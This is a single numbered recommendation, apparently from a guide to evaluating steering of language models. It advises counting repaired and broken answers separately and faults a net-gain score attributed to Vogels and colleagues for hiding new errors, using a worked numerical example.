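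7. **Count repaired and broken answers.** Suppose that a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and steering repairs 20 answers and breaks 12. The score used by Vogels and colleagues divides the net gain of 8 by the 40 answers that were wrong, which gives 0.20 and hides the 12 new errors. With random sampling, the count also needs a second unsteered run for comparison.
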